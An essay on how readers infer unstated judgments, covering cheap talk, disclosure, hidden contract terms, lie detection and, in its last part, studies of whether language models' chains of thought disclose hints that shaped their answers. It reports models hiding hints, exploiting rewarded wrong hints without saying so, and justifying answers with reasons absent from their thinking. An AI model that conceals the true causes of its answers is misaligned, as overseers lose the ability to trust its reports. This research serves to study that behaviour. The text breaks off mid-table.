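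The conclusion also depends heavily on how often critics like the books they review. If they choose books they expect to enjoy and end up liking nine in ten, an honest critic will write three "goods" in a row 73% of the time. After three "goods", the chance that a critic is merely kind is 58%, and the chance that she liked a given book is 94%. A reader who assumes that constant praise must be insincere may be overlooking how the critic picks her books.

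### Cheap talk

The kind critic in this example writes "good" from habit. A more calculating critic would choose each word for its effect, and her readers, knowing she is biased, would allow for that. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed such communication between an informed speaker and a listener who acts on what she tells him. Economists call it cheap talk when a message doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the speaker divides the range of things she might know into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in.

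Suppose a critic's opinion of a book is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The reader wants his estimate to match her opinion. The critic is on good terms with publishers and wants his estimate to be 0.05 higher than her opinion. Each loses the square of the distance between the reader's estimate and the estimate he or she wants. Both know this setup.

She cannot simply state her opinion as a number. If readers believed her numbers, she would add 0.05 to each. Readers would learn to subtract 0.05, which would give her a reason to add more, and so on. Broad categories can remain credible because moving a book up a category would usually raise readers' estimates more than she wants.

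For the categories to be stable, a critic whose opinion falls exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two words on either side. The reader's best estimate for each word is the midpoint of its interval. The estimates for the two words must therefore be equally far from the one the critic wants, which is her opinion plus the bias b. Writing the successive cut-points as a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, this condition simplifies to

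aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is wider than the one below it by 4b, which here is 0.2. With three intervals, the widths are x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4. They must add up to 1, so x is about 0.13 and the cut-points are about 0.13 and 0.47. Four intervals won't fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2. The critic can therefore use at most three messages that mean different things.

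| Message | Critic's opinion | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Weak" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Decent" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Excellent" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A critic whose opinion is 0.40 wants the reader to estimate 0.45. "Decent" would lead him to estimate 0.30, which is 0.15 too low for her, and "excellent" would lead him to estimate 0.73, which is 0.28 too high. She writes "decent", which is true, because it brings his estimate closer to the one she wants.

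Because her bias is upwards, her praise is less precise than her criticism. "Excellent" covers more than half of all books, including some she thinks are slightly below average. On average, her choice of word gives the reader about 1.4 bits of information. His estimates are right on average, so he isn't deceived, but no amount of skill will tell him whether she would have given an "excellent" book 0.5 or 0.95, because she uses the same word for both.

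This hurts the critic too. If she could commit to reporting her exact opinion, the reader's estimate would always be 0.05 below the one she wanted. When she uses three words instead, her average loss is about seven times as large. She would therefore be better off giving up the chance to exaggerate, provided readers could be sure she had.

With a smaller bias, the critic could use more words. In this example, three messages are possible when the bias is below 1/12, and no message is informative once it reaches 1/4. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under further assumptions, the most informative communication possible conveys more as the two parties' preferences grow more alike. But communication can fail even when the bias is small. If readers ignore everything a critic writes, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and readers are right to ignore them.

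### Silence about facts that can be checked

The result is very different when speakers can prove what they say. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical seller who knows how many apples, from 0 to 100, are in a closed box. He may say as little as he likes, but he cannot lie, because the buyer will count the apples.

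Suppose a seller says that a box holds at least six items. If it held seven, he could have said "at least seven" and charged more, so the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Since buyers will assume the worst that his statement allows, he may as well tell them the exact number. Economists call this unravelling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of information about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he chooses to say must leave the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as the truth, whichever product he is selling. A rational buyer's estimates are correct on average, so if none are too low, they must all be correct.

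Milgrom had to rule out the possibility that the buyer had decided to ignore all reports, since the salesman would then have no reason to make informative ones. He did this by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest after any report. A buyer who ignored proof that the product was good would violate that requirement.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theories of direct communication into those that follow Grossman and Milgrom, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie, and those that follow Crawford and Sobel, in which speakers can lie without penalty. Reviewers usually fall between the two. A critic can lie about whether she finished a book, but she may damage her reputation if somebody finds out.

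### What unravelling requires

The argument depends on several conditions, and a reader who infers the worst from silence may be wrong if any of them fails.

Private opinions rarely meet the requirement that others can check what the speaker says. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a promise that a product will make the buyer happy. A critic who loved a novel has no way to prove it, so readers can infer nothing from her failure to do so. She can prove some related facts, such as how many of the author's books she has reviewed or that the publisher paid for her trip to a festival. Readers may therefore learn more when she omits these than when she leaves out her feelings.

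A warranty can take the place of proof. A car dealer can't easily prove that a car is well built, but he can promise to pay if it breaks down. Grossman showed that buyers should therefore be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty. Warranties work less well for books, because a shop that offered refunds to customers who disliked a novel couldn't check whether they really disliked it.

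The listener must also know that the speaker has the information. Milgrom pointed out that his result assumes, in effect, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying what happens when the buyer cannot verify it, but did not pursue the question.

Suppose a publisher sends every new book to a panel of test readers, who give it one to five stars, each rating equally often. The publisher can print the rating on the cover or leave it off, but cannot change it. If buyers know that every book is rated, the same unraveling occurs as with the apples. Buyers might first assume that a book without stars on its cover is average, at three stars, so the publisher prints ratings of four and five. The remaining books then average two stars, so the publisher also prints ratings of three, and then of two. In the end, buyers know that a book without stars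 on its cover received one star.

Now suppose only half the books go to the panel, and buyers can't tell which. A cover may have no stars because the verdict was poor or because there was no verdict. If the publisher prints only verdicts of three stars and above, then for every 100 books, 50 have no stars because nobody tested them and 20 because the panel gave them one or two. The average quality of those 70 books is about 2.6 stars, assuming untested books are as good as tested ones. The publisher has no reason to change this, since two stars would make a book look worse than none. Buyers who see a bare cover should lower their estimate from 3 stars to 2.6, but if they assume the book deserves one star, they will usually be wrong.

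Lack of space can have a similar effect. Grossman gave the example of a doctor whose contribution to the study of ulcers would take four years of medical training to explain. Milgrom analysed a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. In one possible outcome, the salesman reports the most favourable facts and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of these. A book jacket with room for three quotations is an example. If the faintest praise on it is "a solid debut", a reader can infer that the reviews left out were no more enthusiastic, but not that any of them was bad.

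The buyer also knows that a salesman always wants him to think better of the product. Without knowing which way a speaker leans, a listener can't tell what the worst case is. Some critics want to seem generous and others hard to please. In Yoon and colleagues' model, a speaker who wants to look honest is harsher than her opinion warrants. A critic like that might keep quiet about a chapter that moved her, and a reader who took her silence for disappointment would infer the opposite of what she felt.

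### How people read silence

Even when the other conditions hold, listeners have to be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple laboratory game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to disclose it to another.

The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many uninformed players were not sceptical enough when told nothing. They acted in line with their stated beliefs, so their mistake lay in what they believed about silence. How much the informed players withheld was closely related to how they expected the others to react. Those expectations were accurate on average, so withholding bad news was a sensible response to a trusting audience.

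The test panel example shows why such trust stops silence from unravelling. Suppose every book goes to the panel, but buyers take a bare cover to mean 2.2 stars instead of one. The publisher will then leave two-star verdicts off the cover as well. Bare covers will average 1.5 stars, so buyers will overestimate those books, and one-star books will benefit most.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when players did not receive repeated feedback. Ordinary readers usually don't get such feedback either. Someone who buys a dull novel after a favourable review will find out that it is dull, but he may never find out that the reviewer thought so too and chose not to say it. He therefore has little chance to learn what it means when she leaves something out.

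The players in the experiment knew that the other person had the information and could disclose it. In everyday life, a speaker may have had nothing to say on the subject, so the experiment doesn't show that people are generally too trusting. Someone who trusts a salesman too much could still be too suspicious of a friend who forgot to mention something.

### When an omission is evidence

These results support a single rule. An omission is evidence about a speaker's private state to the extent that she would have been less likely to leave the thing out if her state had been different. For two possible states A and B,

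odds of A against B after the omission = odds before × P(omission | A) / P(omission | B)

For example, if the publisher tests half of its books, a one-star book always has a bare cover and a five-star book has a bare cover half the time. A bare cover therefore doubles the odds that the book deserves one star rather than five. If the publisher tested every book, a bare cover would rule out five stars. If it never printed verdicts, buyers would learn nothing from a bare cover, because one-star and five-star books would be equally likely to have one.

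To apply the rule, a reader has to imagine that the truth was more flattering to the speaker, or to whatever she was promoting, and ask whether she would have known it, thought it worth mentioning, and been able to say it credibly. If so, her silence is evidence that the truth is less flattering. The same test applies to a language model that doesn't mention something that influenced its answer.

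Every review leaves out almost everything its author thought, so it is easy to read too much into an omission. Suppose a critic praises a novel's plot and dialogue but doesn't mention the ending. A reader who has followed her for years may know that she leaves out the ending in 10% of her reviews when she liked it and 50% when she didn't. If he thought both equally likely before reading the review, the chance that she disliked this ending is now 5/6. But if she avoids discussing endings because she hates spoiling them, he has learned nothing about what she thought of this one.

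## How readers fill the gaps

A friend who says she "grabbed lunch and went back to work" has not said she ate the lunch, but listeners will assume she did. Readers constantly fill in what a speaker leaves out by assuming that what usually happens also happened this time. They are usually right, and they go wrong mostly when the speaker did, thought or agreed to something unusual.

### Guessing what is typical

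The rule for judging omissions is a form of Bayes' rule, and it also applies to the words a speaker does use. The reader starts with the odds of one possibility against another and multiplies them by how many times more likely those words are under the first than under the second.

Suppose a factory supplies bottles to a drinks company under a contract that has lost a page. The factory made extra bottles because the company forecast that it would need them, and the missing page settled whether the company must pay for them. Suppose also that in nine out of ten such contracts, buyers pay only for goods they have ordered in writing. A reader who knows nothing else about this contract should guess that the company owes nothing for the extra bottles. If he makes the same guess whenever this page is missing, he will be right 90% of the time but wrong about every unusual contract.

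The surviving pages may contain clues. If a duty to send monthly forecasts is three times as common in contracts that make buyers pay for forecast goods as in contracts that don't, finding that duty would lower the odds that the company owes nothing from 9:1 to 3:1. The reader should still guess that it owes nothing. A second independent clue of the same strength would make the odds even, and a third would make them 3:1 that the company must pay. A reader therefore needs more evidence to recognise an unusual term than a usual one, and may recognise it by combining many weak clues when a single clue would not be enough.

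Even a perfect reasoner would misjudge some unusual contracts, because the clues in them are often too weak. She could catch more of them by guessing "unusual" more readily, but she would then misjudge a larger number of ordinary ones.

### Hidden terms in real contracts

Judges face a similar problem when a contract doesn't cover the event that led to a dispute. Legal scholars have generally assumed that the rest of the document offers little evidence of what the parties would have agreed, so a judge who supplies a term must be relying on legal defaults or her own views about policy. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested this assumption by hiding terms the parties had negotiated and written down. They gave readers the rest of the contract and a dispute that the hidden term would settle, then asked them to choose among four outcomes. The researchers could mark the answers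 right or wrong because they knew the hidden term.

They began with three contracts from US court records and wrote the disputes themselves. In one, a talent agency had arranged a concert for a rapper, who cancelled after a fall, and the hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission anyway. In another, an injured worker accepted a $60,000 settlement the day after hiring lawyers, and the hidden clause entitled the lawyers to their full percentage although they had done nothing to obtain the settlement. The third was a bottle contract like the one above, except that the buyer did have to pay for bottles made based on its forecast.

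| Readers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Members of the public (465) | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges (48) | 59% |
| Six language models, full contract | 88% |
| Same models, contract rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| Same models, title only | 68% |

The public did about twice as well as chance. Lawyers did slightly better overall, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their experience helped with the concert and the settlement but hurt with the bottles, where they did worse than the public. Most lawyers who got the bottle contract wrong answered that only signed orders count, which is a common arrangement but not the one these parties had made.

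The comparison with the models may understate what people can do. Members of the public read long legal documents in an online survey for about $12 an hour, and someone with money at stake would probably read more carefully.

A harder follow-up question asked about the details of each hidden term, such as when the agency would lose its commission. About 26% of people answered both questions correctly, compared with 54% of the models' attempts and 6% for random guessing. But the models did worse on the bottle contract, which let the factory charge either the current market price or the cost of materials and storage. In 84 attempts, they correctly concluded that the buyer must pay, but they never identified the price. In 81 of those attempts, they filled the gap with the conspicuous price listed in the contract's first section.

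### How much came from the text

When the models had only a contract's title and the description of the dispute as input, their accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. Random guessing would score 25%, so they kept about two thirds of their lead over chance (43 of 63 percentage points). This matches Arbel and Hoffman's estimate that roughly two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one third from the contract's language.

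The average combines very different results for individual contracts. Removing the text did not reduce accuracy for the settlement or the bottles, but it reduced accuracy almost to chance for the concert. The concert deal seems to have differed from an ordinary agency contract, so the models needed to read the text. The result for the bottles is harder to explain, because Arbel and Hoffman elsewhere describe that term as a departure from commercial norms. The models may have relied on the dispute itself, in which a company asks for extra bottles and then refuses to take them.

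Rewriting the contracts to favour the other side reduced accuracy to 60%. The models' predictions changed with the text, but often not enough, and Arbel and Hoffman call them "excessively obstinate". The models' prior assumptions about such deals evidently outweighed some of the contracts' wording.

A larger test used 119 commercial contracts filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, mostly in 2026. At least two of the six models had finished training before most of these contracts were filed, so they could not have seen them in training. The models recovered the hidden term 87% of the time. They did best with standard documents such as promissory notes (98%) and worst with indemnification provisions (61%), which parties tend to negotiate individually. The models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden term matched the usual market or legal default, and 59.8% of the time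 when it didn't. These two figures are rough, because another language model decided which terms were unusual.

A reader who always guessed the default would get almost none of the unusual terms right, so the models' 59.8% suggests that they were using more than their expectations. Some of the extra information may have come from the questions, though. In a separate set of 60 contracts, models predicted the winner 76% of the time from a description of the dispute alone, where chance is 50%. Reading the contract raised this only to 82%. In a later set of 145 contracts, adding the text raised accuracy from 26% to 49% on disputes that models had mostly got wrong without it, which is a large gain but still no better than chance.

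The models also made similar mistakes. All six got the same five of the 119 contracts wrong, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. One of the five was a licence that let the licensee sublicense its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent. When readers share expectations, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right about an unusual deal.

### Whether there is a right answer to check

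In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein criticise proposals to use language models for legal interpretation, including an earlier one by Arbel and Hoffman. They argue that supporters have not shown the method to be reliable, because small changes to the model, its settings or the wording of a question can reverse the answer. They add that even a perfectly consistent method could measure the wrong thing. For example, a careful survey of breakfast-cereal consumers could establish what they think the surface temperature of the sun is without establishing the actual temperature.

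Arbel and Hoffman quote them as saying that no experiment could show whether such a method is correct, since "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Hiding a term that the parties wrote answers this objection well, because contract interpretation aims mainly at what the parties intended, and here the researchers had a signed record of it.

Arbel and Hoffman's answer on reliability is less complete. They point out that different models gave similar answers even when the prompts varied, and that people disagreed with one another more than the models did. But the models' errors were correlated (0.54 on average between any two models), so consistent answers could still be wrong. They accept this and say that adding more models to a panel does not provide independent verification.

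Part of the dispute is about legitimacy rather than accuracy. Grimmelman and colleagues hold that a court's decision is legitimate because a judge reasoned to it from the legal sources, and a correct prediction does not show that this happened. Arbel and Hoffman do not want models to decide cases either. They propose that each side be allowed to submit a model's prediction as evidence, provided it discloses exactly how it obtained the prediction and lets the other side challenge it.

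### Terms that nobody wrote down

The experiment leaves open how well readers can recover something that nobody wrote. When lawyers draft a clause, they may refer to it elsewhere or adjust other clauses to fit it. In the concert contract, a visible section stated that a cancellation "does not affect the right of Agency to Commission". This was a strong clue, though it left out how much the agency was owed. If the parties had never considered cancellation, the contract probably would not have contained that statement.

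Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge the difference and think hidden terms could be either harder or easier to guess than unwritten ones. Parties tend to write down what is not obvious, which would make hidden terms harder. But models have seen many examples of written terms, and the gaps that reach court may involve events nobody foresaw. If the parties left a point open because they couldn't agree on it, there is no shared intention to recover.

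A private judgment also differs from a hidden contract clause in other ways. Two parties agreed on the clause and wanted a court to be able to enforce it. The clause also had to fit the rest of the deal, since a supplier who takes on more risk usually wants a higher price. A reviewer may never have put her opinion of a novel's ending into words, and it doesn't have to fit her opinion of the dialogue. To check a reader's guess about that opinion, a researcher needs evidence from outside the review, which usually means asking her.

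### Adolescents' messages and their own accounts

In *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), Ding, Zelazny and colleagues compared guesses from private messages with what the writers said about themselves. Eighty US adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behaviours donated their Instagram messages, about 2.4 million in total, and answered questionnaires about the past month. Ten language models predicted the adolescents' answers from that month's messages.

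Some questionnaires concerned events that can happen in messages, such as friends discussing their mental health or someone insulting the adolescent. Others depended more on how she felt about her social life. The table shows results from the better of two ways of searching the messages.

| What the questionnaire measured | Closeness of predicted scores | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| Communication about mental health | 82.0% | 0.35 |
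| Discrimination | 87.2% | 0.27 |
| Negative experiences with peers | 91.6% | 0.20 |
| Belonging | 76.1% | 0.04 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83.3% | −0.06 |
| Social support | 69.4% | −0.08 |

Closeness is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale. Concordance measures whether predictions match individual people's scores:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of predictions + variance of scores + squared difference between their means)

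It equals 1 when every prediction is exactly right and 0 when predictions do not rise or fall with people's scores.

Predictions can be close to people's ratings without showing how those people differ. Suppose five adolescents rate their sense of belonging as 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. A model that predicts 4 for all of them is wrong by 1.2 points on average, or a fifth of the scale's 6-point range, so its closeness is 80%. But because its predictions never vary, their covariance and concordance with the ratings are both zero, and nobody could use them to find the adolescent with the lowest sense of belonging. A reader who learns nothing useful from the messages is safest guessing a typical score for everyone.

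The models' predictions for belonging and comparison with others varied only about half as much as the adolescents' own scores. For social support, the predictions were slightly less accurate than giving everyone the same score regardless of their messages. Adolescents with higher predicted support tended to report a little less of it, with a correlation of −0.22.

Ding and colleagues examined 204 samples of the models' written reasoning to see how they interpreted the messages. In one, a model treated friends' listening and offers of practical help as direct evidence that a participant would report strong support. It predicted a score of 3.8, but she reported 0. Another model found supportive messages, dismissed many of them as casual or as support the participant had given to others, and predicted 0 for someone who reported 3.2. A third took affectionate emojis and frequent conversation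 as proof of belonging and predicted the maximum of 7 for an adolescent whose score was 2.

A supportive message shows that someone offered support, but not that the recipient felt supported. People may also receive more of these messages when they are struggling, which could help explain the negative correlation. Searching for phrases adolescents might use, instead of the questionnaire's wording, improved most predictions but made those about support less accurate.

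The models also made mistakes about visible events. One found several references to suicidal thoughts but did not separate the participant's disclosures from her friends'. It predicted a score of 3.5 for communication about mental health when she had reported 0. Even the highest concordance in the table, 0.35, is much too low for reliable judgments about an individual.

Ding and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the messages, arguing that better reasoning can't recover a feeling that the messages don't contain. That is true when a feeling left no trace in them, but the experiment can't show how often this happened. The ten models tested were all open models that the researchers could run on their own secure computers, and the researchers didn't give the same task to friends, clinicians or more capable models. A better reader might have found signs of loneliness that these models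 missed.

The contrast is also less clear because the support questionnaire covered supportive interactions the adolescents had received, such as friends listening or helping. An adolescent who received supportive messages but reported no support may not have felt supported, may have forgotten the messages, or may have thought they didn't count.

### Thoughts, feelings and lies

Psychologists use a similar comparison to measure empathic accuracy, which is how well people infer what someone else is thinking or feeling. In a method that William Ickes and his colleagues developed, researchers record a conversation and play it back to the people in it. Each person stops the recording wherever she remembers having a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Other people watch the same recording and guess what she was thinking or feeling at each point. Strangers usually do much better than chance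 but miss most of the content, and friends do somewhat better.

Judith Hall and Marianne Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, gave different groups the full video, the sound alone, a transcript or the silent video. Words contributed most to accuracy in inferring thoughts and feelings, tone of voice added to this, and visible cues contributed least. People paid more attention to visible cues when asked about feelings and to words when asked about thoughts. A transcript therefore omits some useful evidence, especially from the voice, but its reader is better placed than someone watching a silent video.

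People also rely on what is typical when they infer what someone else is thinking. In *Reading Between the Minds* (2012), Lewis, Hodges and colleagues asked 161 people to infer what new mothers were thinking. Guesses that fitted common stereotypes of new mothers were more accurate, particularly when the mother's thought was stereotypical. Relying on stereotypes would mislead people about a mother whose thoughts were unusual.

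It is harder to infer what speakers think when they lie, because they are trying to mislead the listener. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no special training or aids. On average, people correctly classified 54% of statements, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe the speaker. They were better at detecting lies they could hear than lies they could only see.

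In these experiments, about half of the statements were usually lies. If only one statement in ten is a lie, believing everything is right 90% of the time. A judge with the average accuracy would call 47% of the lies and 39% of the truths lies. When such a judge says that someone is lying, the chance that she is right is only

(0.1 × 0.47) / (0.1 × 0.47 + 0.9 × 0.39) ≈ 12%

The reader's suspicion has barely changed the odds. A tendency to believe people works well until someone lies, much as a lawyer's expectations work well until the parties agree to something unusual.

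Later research looked for people who are unusually good at detecting lies. In *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Bond and DePaulo found that judges' accuracy varied no more than chance would produce. The speakers differed much more in how honest they seemed, whether or not they were telling the truth.

Readers can be poor at detecting lies even when the words contain useful information, because they can overlook or misuse it. *The Use-the-Best Heuristic Facilitates Deception Detection* (Verschuere et al., 2023) reported nine studies in which people judged handwritten statements, transcripts and interviews. When people used whatever clues they liked, they performed at chance. When the researchers told them to consider only how detailed a statement was, they could consistently distinguish lies from truths. The method may work less well against liars who know about it, since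 they could add more detail.

Knowing the situation can also help people detect lies. An alibi about dinner at a restaurant may sound convincing until the listener learns that the restaurant was closed that night. In *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy* (2010), Blair, Levine and Shaw gave some judges background information that they could compare with what a speaker said. Across several experiments, those judges averaged 75% accuracy, while judges without the information averaged 57%.

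### Committing to one reading

When behaviour has several plausible explanations, a careful reader considers them all until further evidence favours one. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this. They gave eight models 604 short stories in which someone behaved ambiguously towards the narrator, and asked for plausible explanations. In some versions, the narrator also reported symptoms of depression or social anxiety.

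In the models' first answers, only about 5% of explanations expressed high certainty when the narrator made no disclosure, and slightly fewer did when she made one. But a disclosure of depression raised the share of negative explanations from 30% to 39%, although the other person behaved the same way. The models also became more positive about the narrator herself, perhaps to reassure her. A narrator's low mood may affect how she describes an encounter, but it is weak evidence of why the other person acted as he did.

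The narrator then asked about the same event three more times without adding any facts, and finally asked for a clearer answer. By Bayes' rule, a repeated question should not change the odds, because the narrator could ask it whichever explanation was true. Yet the models became more certain and more positive about her. The request for clarity does not fully explain this, because the models were less certain when it came without the earlier questions. Fong and colleagues suggest that the models took the repeated questions as a sign of dissatisfaction with uncertain answers.

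The researchers had language models write the stories and another model rate the answers, so the results may not carry over to real conversations. The study shows that the models' confidence rose without new evidence, but not how often they were wrong, because no story had a correct explanation.

A model can also infer more than its reply reveals. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages from people who had made something, such as a birdhouse, and wanted either recognition or criticism. In six open models, a simple classifier could identify which one the sender wanted from the model's internal activity, even when the sender had only implied it. But three of the models often gave criticism to people who wanted recognition. One of them, with three billion parameters, did so about a third of the time. When Kwon adjusted its internal activity in the direction associated with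 wanting recognition, it almost always responded appropriately. A person reading its original replies would have concluded that it had misunderstood the message.

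## What a language model's stated reasoning omits

Researchers often rely on a model's chain of thought to explain its answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers about systems that use chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought faithfully describing how the model reached its answer. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medicine.

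To test such an account, a researcher has to find the reasons that actually shaped the model's answer in some other way. A machine's private judgment would include, at the least, the factors that change its output. If a model recommends a flat when the rent is 900 euros and rejects the same flat at 1,000, rent is one of those factors, whether or not the model mentions it. The weights that Plunkett and colleagues trained into models were factors of this kind. A researcher can look for such factors by changing one thing in the prompt and checking whether the answer changes, without first deciding whether the model has beliefs or experiences.

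### Whether a model means anything by its reasoning

Philosophers disagree about whether a model's text expresses anyone's intentions. Sceptics doubt that a program trained to predict text has the kind of intention that Grice thought meaning requires. If it has none, nobody is giving a reason when it writes "because". Hilary Putnam made a related point in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), where he imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him and didn't intend to depict him. Putnam thought the same of a machine whose only contact with things was exchanging sentences about them. Many current models also take in images and use tools, so the comparison fits them less well.

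Putnam's earlier work supplies an argument for the other side. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), he admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell. A model's words come from that community's writing, so they may refer to things in the same way. That would make the words about something, but it wouldn't give the model an intention. A defender could follow Dennett and argue that a model is trying to convince its reader if that assumption predicts what it writes. Critics object that, by the same test, a thermostat wants a warm room, a consequence Dennett was willing to accept.

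Researchers can test the accuracy of a model's stated reasoning without settling whether the model has intentions. A thermometer has no intentions, and its reading can still be wrong. The test compares what a chain of thought would lead a reader to believe about the causes of an answer with the actual causes. A mismatch could be a lie or an honest mistake if models have intentions, and is more like a faulty reading if they don't, but someone who relied on the text would be wrong about the causes either way.

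### Adding a hint

The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example A.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model's answer moves from A to C.
4. Check whether the model mentions the hint in its reasoning.

Since nothing else in the prompt has changed, the hint very probably helped cause the new answer in the remaining cases, and the researcher knows this before reading the model's reasoning.

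The design goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). In one version, they arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. Two models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often picked whatever was in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models never mentioned the position in their explanations and gave detailed reasons for their wrong answers instead. Researchers can give a model the same question with and without the influence and see which answers change, whereas Nisbett and Wilson couldn't tell which of their shoppers the position of the stockings had influenced.

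In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. For a group of more troubling hints, such as a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

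Under the rule for judging omissions, a reader can learn little at these rates from finding no mention of a hint. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint decided a particular answer, and that the model never mentions a hint it didn't use. If the model mentions 25% of the hints it does use, finding no mention lowers that chance only to 43%. If it mentioned 90% of them, the chance would fall to 9%.

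Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In a separate experiment, training Claude to rely more on its reasoning in hard maths and coding problems at first made it mention hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

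Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were contrived and the questions easy enough to answer without written reasoning. Leaving out an influence might be harder when a model has to work through the problem in writing. Both models are more than a year and a half old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

### Twelve open-weight models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The five kinds that added text to the prompt moved the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

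DeepSeek R1 scored about 75% here, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the difference may be due to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a judge that accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. A model's rate of disclosure therefore varies between experiments.

The rate also depends on how researchers recognise an acknowledgment. In a second method, Young accepted any chain containing a characteristic phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

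| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The results of the phrase search and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, differ most for the professor hint. The judge had to determine whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. If a model cites the professor and then argues for the same answer on other grounds, the phrase search would count that response, but the judge might not.

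In some cases the model may be right not to mention the hint, because its answer may have changed by chance. The sixth kind of hint only reordered the options so that the target came first, and answers changed to the target in 186 of 5,976 attempts, or about 3%. If answers change to the target that often by chance, chance could account for over a quarter of the 650 cases in which the hint was a supposed earlier answer. It could account for a much smaller share of the cases with the hint about unauthorised access, where more than half of all answers changed.

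In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the models' thinking text with the visible answers that followed it in 10,506 cases where a model gave a hinted answer that was wrong. A case counted as divergent if the thinking text contained at least one keyword associated with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized", and the visible answer contained none. By this definition, 55.4% of the cases diverged. Another 32.4% had keywords in both texts, 11.8% had them in neither, and 0.5% had them only in the visible answer. The divergence rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

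These figures are weak evidence of widespread concealment, because in the models with the most divergence, the visible answer was usually just a letter, such as "C", which leaves out every reason, including the hint. The keywords also included ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear in a long chain of thought for reasons unrelated to the hint. The study does show that someone who sees only the answers will miss many influences that are visible in the thinking text.

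Some answers were more misleading. On a question about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, DeepSeek R1 wrote in its thinking text that high blood sugar supported option B, but it followed the hint and chose D. Its visible answer justified D with the claim that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, an argument that appeared nowhere in the thinking text. Young found examples like this among more than 60 cases examined by hand, but doesn't report how common they were.

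### Explaining a reason the model did not write

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open-weight models for lists that almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a reason for leaving that item out. Some reasons were plausible, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others were hostile, for example that the model hated humans and would therefore avoid Einstein. Afterwards the researchers asked the model why the item was missing.

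| Model | Item listed, nothing inserted | After hostile reason | After plausible reason | Disclosed hostile reason | Disclosed plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
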